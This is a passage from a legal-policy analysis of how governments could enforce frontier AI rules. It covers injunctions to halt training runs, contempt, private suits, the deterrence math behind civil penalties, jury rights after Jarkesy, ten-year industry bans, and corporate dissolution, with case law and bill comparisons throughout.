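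Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, would have kept a sliding scale that lets a plaintiff with a very strong legal case get an injunction even if harm is less likely. The federal appeals court for California and other western states still uses a sliding scale for the strength of the legal case, but since *Winter* it has required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely.

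### No easier test for agencies

Some agencies used to face an easier test. In 1947 Congress let the National Labor Relations Board ask for a "just and proper" injunction while the board decided a labour dispute. Several appeals courts mainly asked whether the board had reasonable cause to believe that an employer had broken the law. A legal theory could meet this standard if it was "substantial and not frivolous". Under this test, a judge in Tennessee granted the board an injunction against Starbucks, which had fired seven Memphis employees who were trying to form a union.

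The Supreme Court rejected the lenient test on 13 June 2024 by eight votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. Justice Clarence Thomas held that Congress had not displaced the four-part test, and he refused to defer to what he called an agency's "convenient litigating position". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the four-part test applied but would have given the board's views some weight. She noted that in 2023 the board had handled nearly 20,000 charges and authorised only 14 requests for injunctions.

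An AI regulator should therefore expect to need evidence that a training run is dangerous, not just its lawyers' assertions. *Labor Law — National Labor Relations Board — Deference — Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts can still defer to an administrative law judge (an agency's in-house judge) who has already ruled after a hearing. That would help an AI regulator only if its in-house judges worked very fast. The labour board's judges took an average of 286 days in 2021.

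The change may matter less in practice than in theory. The same comment cites research showing that judges refused nearly half of the board's requests in regions that used the lenient test, and about 30 percent in regions that used the four-part test. The board may have brought stronger cases where it expected a stricter judge.

Congress can still create an easier test if it says so plainly. The law firm Skadden's note *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2024) quotes the Court as saying that the four factors apply "absent a clear command from Congress". The Court did not consider the words "just and proper" clear enough.

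### California's presumption for governments

California's state courts treat public plaintiffs more favorably. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (Bird 1983), a hazardous-waste company had a permit to dispose of geothermal and pesticide waste in the desert. The county's planning director found that about two-thirds of the waste arriving over two months came from other industries. The county asked for an injunction, and the company objected that the trial judge had not weighed the harm to its business.

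Bird held that if the law specifically authorises an injunction and the government will probably win at trial, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. By forbidding the conduct and providing for injunctions, the legislature has already decided that the conduct is harmful. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harms and considers the strength of the government's case.

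The waste company could not rebut the presumption. It would lose a good deal of revenue, but it could go on handling the waste its permit allowed. Similarly, an AI developer could keep selling its existing models if a judge stopped its training run. It would have a better argument if it could show that a few months' delay would make it permanently lose its customers or its leading researchers.

The presumption also covers orders to take action, according to a digest by the law firm Severson, although judges examine such orders more closely. A court could therefore apply the presumption if a state asked for an order to build a missing shutdown capability.

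Attorney General Rob Bonta has a reasonable argument for relying on the presumption in his suit against OpenAI, because the unfair competition law authorises injunctions. A breach of SB 53 alone would not create the presumption.

Private plaintiffs do not get the same help. In a 2023 California Court of Appeal case, a canal company sued to stop a water pipeline that a local utility had approved without the required environmental review. The trial judge refused an injunction because nothing showed harm to the public. The appeal judges thought the utility had almost certainly broken the law and told the trial judge to reconsider, according to Perkins Coie's *Preliminary Injunctions in CEQA Cases Require an Evaluation of Harm*. CEQA Developments explains that the public's loss of information could count as harm even without physical damage, but the court would not presume that this harm was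 enough. The same reasoning would help a plaintiff who complained that a developer had never filed a safety case.

Even with the presumption, the injunction in the waste dispute took about six months. The county sued in February 1981, the judge held hearings on nine days between May and July, and the injunction came in August. Much of the argument was about what the permit's ambiguous wording allowed. A regulator could avoid that delay by stating a maximum number of operations and a list of permitted uses in each training licence.

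### Posner's formula

Another way to decide is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. A judge may refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who turns out to be right, or grant one to a plaintiff who turns out to be wrong. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a contract dispute over surgical staplers, expressed the comparison as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

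P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Posner would also include harm to third parties, so harm to public safety can count towards Hp and the lost benefits of a new model towards Hd.

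Suppose stopping a training run would cost the developer $1 billion in delay, and wrongly refusing to stop it would cost the public $100 billion. The two sides of the formula are equal when P, the government's chance of winning, is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If that chance were 2 percent, the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction would be $2 billion and the expected cost of wrongly granting it would be $0.98 billion, so the judge should stop the run.

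P is the chance that the government wins the lawsuit, while the chance of a catastrophe affects Hp. For example, a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. If the judge thought the chance was only one in 100,000, Hp would fall to $100 million and the government would need about a 91 percent chance of winning. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate precisely.

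A plaintiff normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves wrongful. The distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million. Federal rules exempt the United States from this requirement, so a developer that eventually won would have trouble recovering the $1 billion it lost. A judge applying the formula should therefore treat most of that loss as irreparable.

The formula conflicts with *Winter* when the probabilities are small. *Winter* requires the government to show that it is likely to win and that the disaster is likely to happen, and a 1 percent chance of either is not enough. Posner offered his formula as a summary of the familiar factors, not as a new legal standard, and the Supreme Court's later decision in *Winter* binds trial judges in any case.

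Without a minimum probability of harm, anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could stop almost any new technology. But with one, a judge might stop the certain demolition of one historic building while allowing an activity with a 10 percent chance of killing a million people. The government could argue that exposing people to such a risk is itself an irreparable harm, whether or not the disaster follows, but a judge might not agree.

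### Making unlicensed training the wrong

A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by authorising injunctions against unlicensed training. The government would then need to prove only how large the training run was and that the developer had no licence, so its chance of winning might be 95 percent even if the chance of a catastrophe was tiny or unknown.

The question of irreparable harm would remain unless the statute settled it with unusually firm wording. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a department store broke wartime price controls by mistake. The statute provided that an injunction or other order "shall be granted" on proof of a violation, but the Supreme Court still let the trial judge refuse an injunction. Section 2280 is worded almost identically but uses the weaker "may", so an AI law that copied it word for word would probably leave judges free to weigh what an injunction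 would cost the developer.

The Supreme Court was stricter in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). It stopped a nearly finished dam, on which the government had spent more than $100 million, because the dam would have destroyed the habitat of a small endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act forbade this without exception, and the Court concluded that Congress had already chosen to protect endangered species whatever the cost. Congress exempted the dam the following year.

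An AI statute could state that unlicensed training above the threshold irreparably harms the public. It could require the judge to halt a run once the government shows that it will probably prove the run is unlicensed and above the threshold, and forbid the judge to weigh the harm from delaying the run. This would also halt harmless runs whose owners had made a clerical mistake, so the statute might let the judge postpone the order for a few days while the agency checked its register.

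### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest American example of a court stopping a dangerous disclosure before it caused harm is the case of *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without access to classified documents, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked officials to check its accuracy.

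Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused on 7 March, and the government sued the next day. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a temporary restraining order on 9 March after hearing both sides. Both sides agreed to postpone the next hearing to 26 March, when Warren proposed mediation. When that failed, he issued the preliminary injunction, with formal findings dated 28 March. The process took 29 days from the arrival of the manuscript.

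The government relied on section 2280 and on another part of the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing restricted data about nuclear weapons when there is reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. All the evidence was written. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help nuclear weapons spread. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the article described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb and that the public literature did not. The magazine's experts disagreed. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions. A judge in an AI case would also face conflicting experts, and many of the best ones work for the developer or its rivals.

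Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He then compared the possible mistakes, much as Posner would seven years later, and found what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom to publish, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

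He also found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That finding is harder to accept, because any country that used the article would have needed years of further work. A court that applied *Winter* strictly might require much better evidence that the harm was likely.

The injunction became useless after about six months because it bound the magazine but could not stop others from disclosing similar information. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a researcher found government reports on bomb design that officials had declassified by mistake. In June, Warren declined to treat this as grounds for lifting the order. On 16 September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out a similar design from public sources. The government dropped its case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on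 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The article appeared in November, according to Parker (2009) in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

An injunction against publishing a model's weights could fail in the same way, since one outsider with a copy could post it. A training run is easier to restrain because nobody can repeat it without thousands of chips. But the lawsuit might spread dangerous knowledge. Some government scientists complained in 1979 that official statements in the case had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right. If the government sued to stop a run because of its training method, every competitor would learn that the method probably worked. The government should therefore ask the court to seal the technical evidence.

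### Contempt of court

A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. Even if the company believes the order is wrong, it must usually obey until a court changes the order. The judge can respond with civil contempt, which pressures the company to comply or compensates the other side, or with criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience.

Suppose a judge orders a developer to shut down a cluster by noon on Friday and sets a fine of $10 million for each day after that. The fine is civil because the company can stop it by complying. The judge can impose it without a jury, usually on clear and convincing evidence. The judge can also jail an executive who has the power to comply but refuses, until they comply. The order must be clear, because under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) a judge should not find civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order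 covered the conduct. An order to disconnect named machines would avoid the doubt that an order to stop "unsafe training" would invite.

Courts must give defendants more procedural protection before imposing heavy fines for past disobedience. The leading case is *International Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Bagwell* (1994). During a coal strike in 1989, a Virginia judge ordered a union to stop blocking roads and threatening workers, among many other things. The judge announced fines of $100,000 for each violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. The fines came to more than $64 million, including $52 million payable to the state and two counties.

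The Supreme Court held that the $52 million in fines was a criminal punishment, so the union had a right to a jury trial and to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The fines did not compensate anyone for a measured loss, and the union could not reduce them afterwards by complying. They were also for hundreds of out-of-court breaches of what amounted to a detailed code of conduct. The judge had announced the amounts in advance, but that did not make the fines civil.

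A government lawyer should therefore ask for a few specific actions, such as switching off the cluster and handing the weights to a custodian, backed by daily fines. If the order contained 40 rules about how to conduct tests, and the judge later wanted to fine the company $50 million for breaking them, *Bagwell* would probably require a jury. The government would then have to meet the criminal standard of proof, which it had hoped to avoid by suing in civil court.

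Daily fines for continuing a training run also lose their purpose once a defiant company finishes the run. The judge could still fine the company every day until it surrendered the weights. Punishing it for having disobeyed the order to stop would take a criminal contempt case, and a president could pardon the company for criminal contempt of a federal court. The pardon power does not extend to civil contempt, which gives the government another reason to ask for the order on the weights at the beginning.

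### Suits by private parties

Private parties can also ask for injunctions, but in federal court they first need standing, which means a personal stake in the case. They must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused or will cause it, and that the court can remedy it. Someone who sues out of fear that a future AI system will kill everyone is alleging an injury that everyone shares, and judges usually find such an injury too general and uncertain for standing.

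The plaintiffs in *Winter* could more easily show personal harm, because they regularly watched, studied and photographed marine mammals in the wild and injury to the animals would affect them. They still lost when the Court weighed their interests against the Navy's.

A company that an AI agent had already hacked would have a better claim than a worried citizen, but a past injury alone does not justify an order about future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had choked seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of July's breach, but to stop further training it would have to show that another attack on its own systems was likely.

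A plaintiff would also have trouble proving its case, because an outsider can't inspect a developer's chips or test an unreleased model, and a court will normally order the company to hand over documents only after the lawsuit has begun. A private plaintiff may also have to post a bond. Judges sometimes set a nominal amount for public-interest groups, but a judge who believed a delay would cost the developer $1 billion could demand far more than a charity could raise.

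Private groups can instead sue the regulator. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth challenged the licences of 20 nuclear power plants, arguing that the Atomic Energy Commission had relied on inadequate interim standards for emergency cooling (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). This kind of suit is possible only where there is a licensing system, but the plaintiffs can work from the agency's records and do not have to uncover the company's secrets.

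A statute can also let outsiders take part before the agency decides. Several unions used the Atomic Energy Act to oppose a reactor near Detroit, arguing that it threatened their members' safety and property. *Atomic Energy Law — Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes how a federal appeals court set aside the construction permit because the commission had not made the required safety findings. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1961, and the company finished the reactor. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

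## Civil penalties, industry bans and dissolution

An injunction works only if officials find the training run and reach a judge before it ends. A civil penalty can work earlier, because a company that expects to lose money by breaking the law may never start the run. But the company has to believe that the penalty is large and that it will have to pay, and the sums in most American laws and bills are too small to deter it.

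### When a penalty deters

Let G be what a company gains by carrying on with a forbidden training run, F the penalty, and p the chance that the government discovers the violation and collects. The company's expected profit is G − p × F, so the penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. To apply it to AI, we need an estimate of G. According to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $5 billion a quarter. Suppose a company of that size could raise its sales by a fifth for one quarter by finishing a model three months before its rivals. G would be $1 billion, ignoring costs. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion if the government had an even chance of collecting it, and $10 billion if the chance were one in ten. G may well be higher, since some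 of the new customers would stay after the rivals caught up.

The government can set a smaller penalty if it also takes away the gain. If officials seize the model's weights when they catch a violation, the company keeps G only if it isn't caught, and the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. With an even chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed only $1 billion. With a one-in-ten chance, it still has to exceed $9 billion, so seizure helps much less when violations are easy to hide.

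A daily penalty gives a company less reason to stop as its training run nears completion. Suppose a company is certain to pay $10 million a day, and its 100-day run will produce a model worth $1 billion. By day 90 the company owes $900 million whatever it does next. Stopping would save it only $100 million and mean giving up the model, so it will finish the run. A statute could correct this by cancelling part of the accumulated penalty if the company stops, or by continuing the daily charge until the company gives up the weights.

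The formula also assumes that the company can pay. A start-up with $300 million in the bank has no more to fear from a $2 billion penalty than from a $300 million one, because its shareholders don't have to cover the rest. Some founders also think it vital to build superintelligence before a rival does, and they may accept a penalty that would deter an ordinary business.

### Penalties for a $500 million training run

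Suppose a company's training run uses $500 million of computing power and lasts 100 days, with the violation continuing throughout. The table shows what the company could owe under each law. The laws punish different conduct, so a company that trained a dangerous model might owe a large sum under one and nothing under another.

| Text | What triggers the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety | Up to $50 million, or $150 million for a later violation |
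| RAISE Act, as amended | Failing to publish or report, making a false statement, or breaking the company's own safety framework | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Developing a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file | $100,000, plus unpaid fees |
| SB 53 | Much the same conduct as the RAISE Act's $1 million penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |
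| S. 2938 (bill) | Refusing to take part in federal testing, or deploying a model while refusing | At least $100 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Breaking the rules on emergency orders | Up to $2 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Other violations, such as having no shutdown capability | Up to $200 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breaching an emergency order | Up to $1 billion for one continuing violation |
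| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breaking the duties on disclosure or outside verification | Up to $100 million for one continuing violation |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or refusing a Commission request, deliberately or through negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

Only the Kill Switch Act's penalty for defying an order clearly exceeds the $1 billion gain in the example. That penalty would deter the company only if the company thought it more likely than not that it would have to pay in full. For one continuing breach of a FRONTIER Act order, the maximum penalty would equal the company's gain, so the company would expect to profit from defiance if it had any doubt that the penalty would be collected. However, an order with several restrictions might produce several violations a day, and so a larger penalty. The secretary would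 also need more than one order to cover the 100 days, because no single order lasts that long. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, wilful violations of an order would also be a crime.

The Kill Switch Act sets maximum penalties of $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of its emergency section. That section requires a company to notify users and preserve the weights, as well as obey a shutdown order. A company that shut down its model but failed to notify users could therefore face the same maximum as one that ignored the order. In practice, the first company should face a smaller penalty, because the secretary would have to consider good faith, past violations and whether the company reported itself.

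The US House of Representatives text also excuses a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty form, but a company might also call a failed off switch a technical defect, and 30 days is almost a third of the training run. A drafter could limit the exception to reporting duties.

Besides its ban on deployment, S. 2938 has rules that would apply during training. In the text on Legisletter, "developer" includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and developers must hand over code, training data and model weights when the Energy Secretary asks for them. A company that refused during training would owe at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the model, but a company that cooperated could finish its run.

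The maximum European fine depends on the company's turnover, not on the size of the training run. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, and one with $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's size, could owe $12 billion. A start-up without sales would face at most €15 million. The act's better-known ceiling of 7 percent applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

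Small penalties can also add up to a large sum if a court counts many violations. California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The penalty in the OpenAI case would be trivial if the judge treated the whole attack as one violation, but might be substantial if the judge counted each act by hundreds of agents.

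### Evidence that fines change behaviour

A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then just under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison. Late arrivals at the six centres rose for several weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents went on coming late. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the resulting paper, suggests that parents had come to see the teachers' extra time as something they could buy.

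New York's charge of $1,000 a day for developing a model without a filing might have a similar effect. A company that would hesitate to defy the state openly could record the charge as an expense and consider the matter settled. But the experiment tested a tiny fine on individuals who had previously felt some guilt. It gives no reason to think that a large penalty would increase violations, and a company with a legal department probably calculates the cost of a violation anyway.

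Studies of pollution are more encouraging. Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi (1990) followed American pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s and found that an inspection reduced the pollution a mill discharged by about 20 percent. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that an additional fine in the same industry reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills improved after they saw that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Wayne Gray and Shimshack reviewed this literature in 2011 and concluded that inspections and enforcement substantially reduce violations, both at the plants that regulators punish and at others.

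These results depend on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Mills regularly measure their discharges and compare them with the limit in a permit, and a regulator that deals with many mills has many chances to build a reputation for enforcement. Only a few companies train frontier models, perhaps once or twice a year each, so a regulator might issue its first fine after the most important training run. The comparison with mills works poorly for a rule against "unreasonable risk" and best for a licensing law with a compute threshold, because an inspector can count operations much as an inspector measures waste water.

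The best-known American example of a civil penalty against a very rich company is Facebook's. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. Facebook's share price rose when newspapers reported the amount. Investors had probably feared something worse, so the rise does not prove that the fine had no effect on the company's conduct. Still, Facebook could pay this record penalty out of a few months' profits.

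### The right to a jury

A company that faces a large penalty will also dispute who may impose it. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", which courts read as the kinds of claims that English courts of law once heard. Injunctions came from separate courts of equity, which sat without juries, so the government can usually get an injunction without a jury.

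In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sued a property developer for filling wetlands in Virginia without a permit. The trial judge denied him a jury and imposed penalties. The Supreme Court held that a civil penalty punishes as well as compensates, so a jury had to decide whether he had broken the law, though the judge could still set the amount. If the Attorney General sued an AI developer for penalties in federal court, a jury would therefore decide whether the training run had crossed the threshold, and the judge would set the penalty.

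Congress has often avoided juries by letting agencies impose penalties themselves. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), a case about small fines for unsafe workplaces. The Court reasoned that because Congress had created new duties that did not exist in common law, it could let an agency enforce them. Lawyers call this the public rights exception.

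In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court narrowed the exception by six votes to three. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The majority held that the manager and his firm had a right to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and the case closely resembled the fraud cases that common law courts had always heard. The Court didn't overrule *Atlas Roofing*, but said that the workplace rules in that case resembled a detailed building code more than the common law.

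Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) procedure for imposing fines because its orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The agency had assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. A company can ignore an FCC penalty, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. At that trial, the jury decides the facts afresh. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly by garnishing wages or taking money from tax refunds.

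The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law, so a judge alone could decide the state's claim for penalties against OpenAI.

### Could Homeland Security collect its penalties?

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would assess penalties after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill does not mention a jury or explain how the secretary would collect the money. The secretary could separately ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief".

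The penalties look much like the ones in *Jarkesy*. The bill requires the secretary to consider the company's culpability and previous violations, and the Court treated similar factors as a sign that the SEC's penalties were punishment. A general federal debt-collection statute might also let the department deduct an assessed penalty from the company's tax refunds or government contract payments, in which case the secretary could collect without going before a jury.

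The government's best answer would be to cite *Atlas Roofing*. No common law court ever required anyone to keep an off switch for an AI model, and a technical standard for shutdown would resemble a building code. This is a good argument for the $2 million daily penalty, but a little weaker for the $20 million one if the order rests on damage the model has done, because the company could compare the case to an ordinary nuisance or negligence claim. After *Jarkesy*, nobody can be sure that the current justices would extend *Atlas Roofing* to a $2 billion penalty.

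Congress could remove most of the legal risk by copying the FCC's procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that a statute would have to require no payment until the government has proved its case to a jury, charge no interest in the meantime, and bar use of the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings. This procedure would make the penalty legally safe but a much weaker deterrent, because the company could ignore the secretary's assessment while it finished its model. Congress could instead let the company choose between the agency's hearing and a federal court.

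This could weaken deterrence considerably. Suppose the secretary has a 90 percent chance of proving to the department's satisfaction that a company defied an order, the Justice Department has a 70 percent chance of then suing, and the government would win 80 percent of such trials. The government's chance of collecting is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 percent, so a $2 billion penalty has an expected cost of about $1 billion. If the company would pay four years later and discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the expected cost today is only about $690 million. That is less than the $1 billion gain, so even the largest penalty in the table would no longer deter the company.

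The Congressional Research Service expects more companies to refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, and notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own cases. This power would help an AI regulator, since the Justice Department might have other priorities or might not want to fight a company the president favoured.

### Ten-year industry bans

A penalty on a company may not affect the people who make its decisions, so the Sanders–Casar bill would add sanctions against individuals. The worst offenders could go to prison, and Wilkins reports that employees could also be banned from the industry for ten years.

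An industry ban could be a stronger threat than a fine, because a company can repay an executive's fine through a bonus but cannot undo a ten-year ban. Training a frontier model also depends on a fairly small number of experienced people, and losing 30 of them might delay a project more than losing $100 million. Even a start-up that could not pay a large penalty would have trouble recruiting engineers for an unlawful project if they risked being banned from the industry.

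The threat of an industry ban would work less well on a founder who was already rich or an engineer willing to work abroad. Congress would also have to decide whom to ban. The chief executive who approved an unlicensed run is an easy case, but a technician who replaced broken chips may not have known that the company lacked a licence. If the ban reached everyone involved, cautious people might avoid safety jobs at AI companies, which would leave the riskiest projects to less careful staff. A better rule would cover people who knew of the violation and had the authority to stop it, and would protect anyone who reported it promptly.

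Some of the people who could face these sanctions support the bill. Employees at several leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They may believe they would stop if every competitor had to stop too.

### The "corporate death penalty"

Companies that violated the Sanders–Casar bill would face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. According to *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a court would order the dissolution.

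If the penalty is dissolution, F in the deterrence formula is the value of the whole company. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.3 percent chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, which outweighs a gain of $1 billion. But the threat deters only if the company believes it, and the company would know that judges are reluctant to dissolve a business that also runs a popular search engine, an email service and a cloud service used by hospitals. The company might also train the model through a subsidiary with few other assets, so the statute would have to specify which company in the group would be dissolved. Dissolution would do little to deter a start-up whose only valuable project was the forbidden one.

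The sanction would also apply to more than superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would cover any company that attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions or its temporary pause, which applies to training runs starting at 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size costs about $14 million at the prices used earlier. A company could therefore risk dissolution for training a model with less compute than GPT-4 required, unless judges could impose milder sanctions for lesser violations.

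Federal law has some precedents for dissolution. RICO, the 1970 racketeering statute, lets a federal judge order the dissolution of an enterprise in a civil case, with due provision for innocent people's rights. Since 1992, regulators have also been able to end the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. But most large American companies get their charters from a state, usually Delaware, so Congress would need to state clearly that a federal court could dissolve them.

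A company shut down by mistake would be very hard to restore. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron investigation. The firm gave up its right to audit public companies that August and soon almost ceased to exist, with the loss of about 28,000 American jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions, but this came too late to save the firm.

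Dissolution might also fail to stop the development. A company that closes normally sells its property to pay its debts, so a buyer could acquire its chips and a partly trained model. Its engineers could take what they had learned to a competitor. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would be in charge of destroying superintelligent systems, but a partly trained model might not count as one. A dissolution order would therefore need to name a custodian for the weights or require their deletion. The ten-year ban would keep the employees most responsible for the project from repeating it elsewhere.

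### When a civil sanction counts as punishment

Congress can call a sanction civil, but a court may still treat it as criminal punishment. The government would then have to give the defendant the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The usual list of considerations comes from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). An American had gone to Mexico to avoid military service in the Second World War, and a statute took away his citizenship without a trial. The Supreme Court found that this was punishment. It said that judges should ask:

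- whether the sanction restrains or disables the person
- whether history has regarded it as punishment
- whether it requires a finding of guilty knowledge
- whether it serves retribution and deterrence
- whether the conduct is already a crime
- whether the sanction has another purpose
- whether it is excessive for that purpose

In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Court made it harder to challenge a penalty's civil label. The operator of an oil drilling site in Oklahoma had reported a spill, as the law required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. He argued that using his report against him violated his right not to incriminate himself. The Court held that the penalty was civil, and that only "the clearest proof" could override Congress's label.

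*Hudson v. United States* (1997) is the most useful case for AI because it concerned both a fine and an industry ban. A federal regulator accused three Oklahoma bankers of arranging improper loans. They agreed to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking unless the regulator consented. When prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, the bankers objected that the government was punishing them twice. The Court disagreed because Congress had called the penalties civil and let an agency impose them, and because neither fines nor bans from a profession had historically counted as criminal punishment. The penalties were also meant to deter others, but that was not enough to make them criminal.

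*Hudson* and *Jarkesy* both concern whether a fine is a punishment, but they do not conflict. A fine can be punitive enough to require a jury in a civil case without requiring the other protections of a criminal trial.

A ten-year ban from AI development would therefore probably be civil if an agency imposed it after a hearing, to protect the public from people who had ignored safety rules. Lower courts have accepted harsher bans. In *Bae v. Shalala* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a permanent ban from the drug industry for the former president of a generic drug company, who had made an illegal payment to an official. The court viewed the ban as protecting the integrity of drug approval. A court would be more likely to treat the AI ban as criminal punishment if Congress applied it only to people whom a jury had convicted, made it part of their sentence and described it as retribution.

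Dissolution is harder to defend as a civil penalty. States have long used civil proceedings to cancel the charters of companies that abuse them, which supports the civil label. But a company's lawyers would argue that dissolution is a criminal punishment, because it disables the company completely and the bill would make the same conduct a crime. They would also quote the sponsors, who use the words "death penalty" and compare the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Congress could strengthen the civil label by putting dissolution in a separate section and allowing it only where a judge finds that no lesser order would make the company comply.

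S. 2938 doesn't specify whether its $1 million daily fine is civil or who would impose it. The bill provides that a violator "shall be fined", a phrase common in criminal statutes. If a court treated the fine as criminal, a jury would have to decide how long the violation lasted. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, an offense with a maximum fine of $50,000 a day. The trial judge calculated the total maximum from 762 days of violation, but the Supreme Court held that the jury had to find any fact that raised the maximum fine. Adding the word "civil" to the bill would spare the government this argument.

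The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court has applied this limit to civil sanctions that are partly meant to punish. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to declare $357,144 in cash as he left the country, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Court found this grossly disproportionate because the money was lawful and the offence was only a failure to report.

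This limit is awkward for a regulator that seldom catches violators. If the government has a one-in-ten chance of collecting, the penalty under the formula must exceed $10 billion to deter a $1 billion gain. But a judge would compare that penalty with the seriousness of one company's violation, which may have hurt nobody. The government could argue that the risk itself was grave. Improving the chance of detection would be safer, for example by paying informants. The SEC pays people who report securities violations between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, and a similar reward would give every engineer on a secret training run a reason to report it.

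## What each route must prove, and what criminal liability adds

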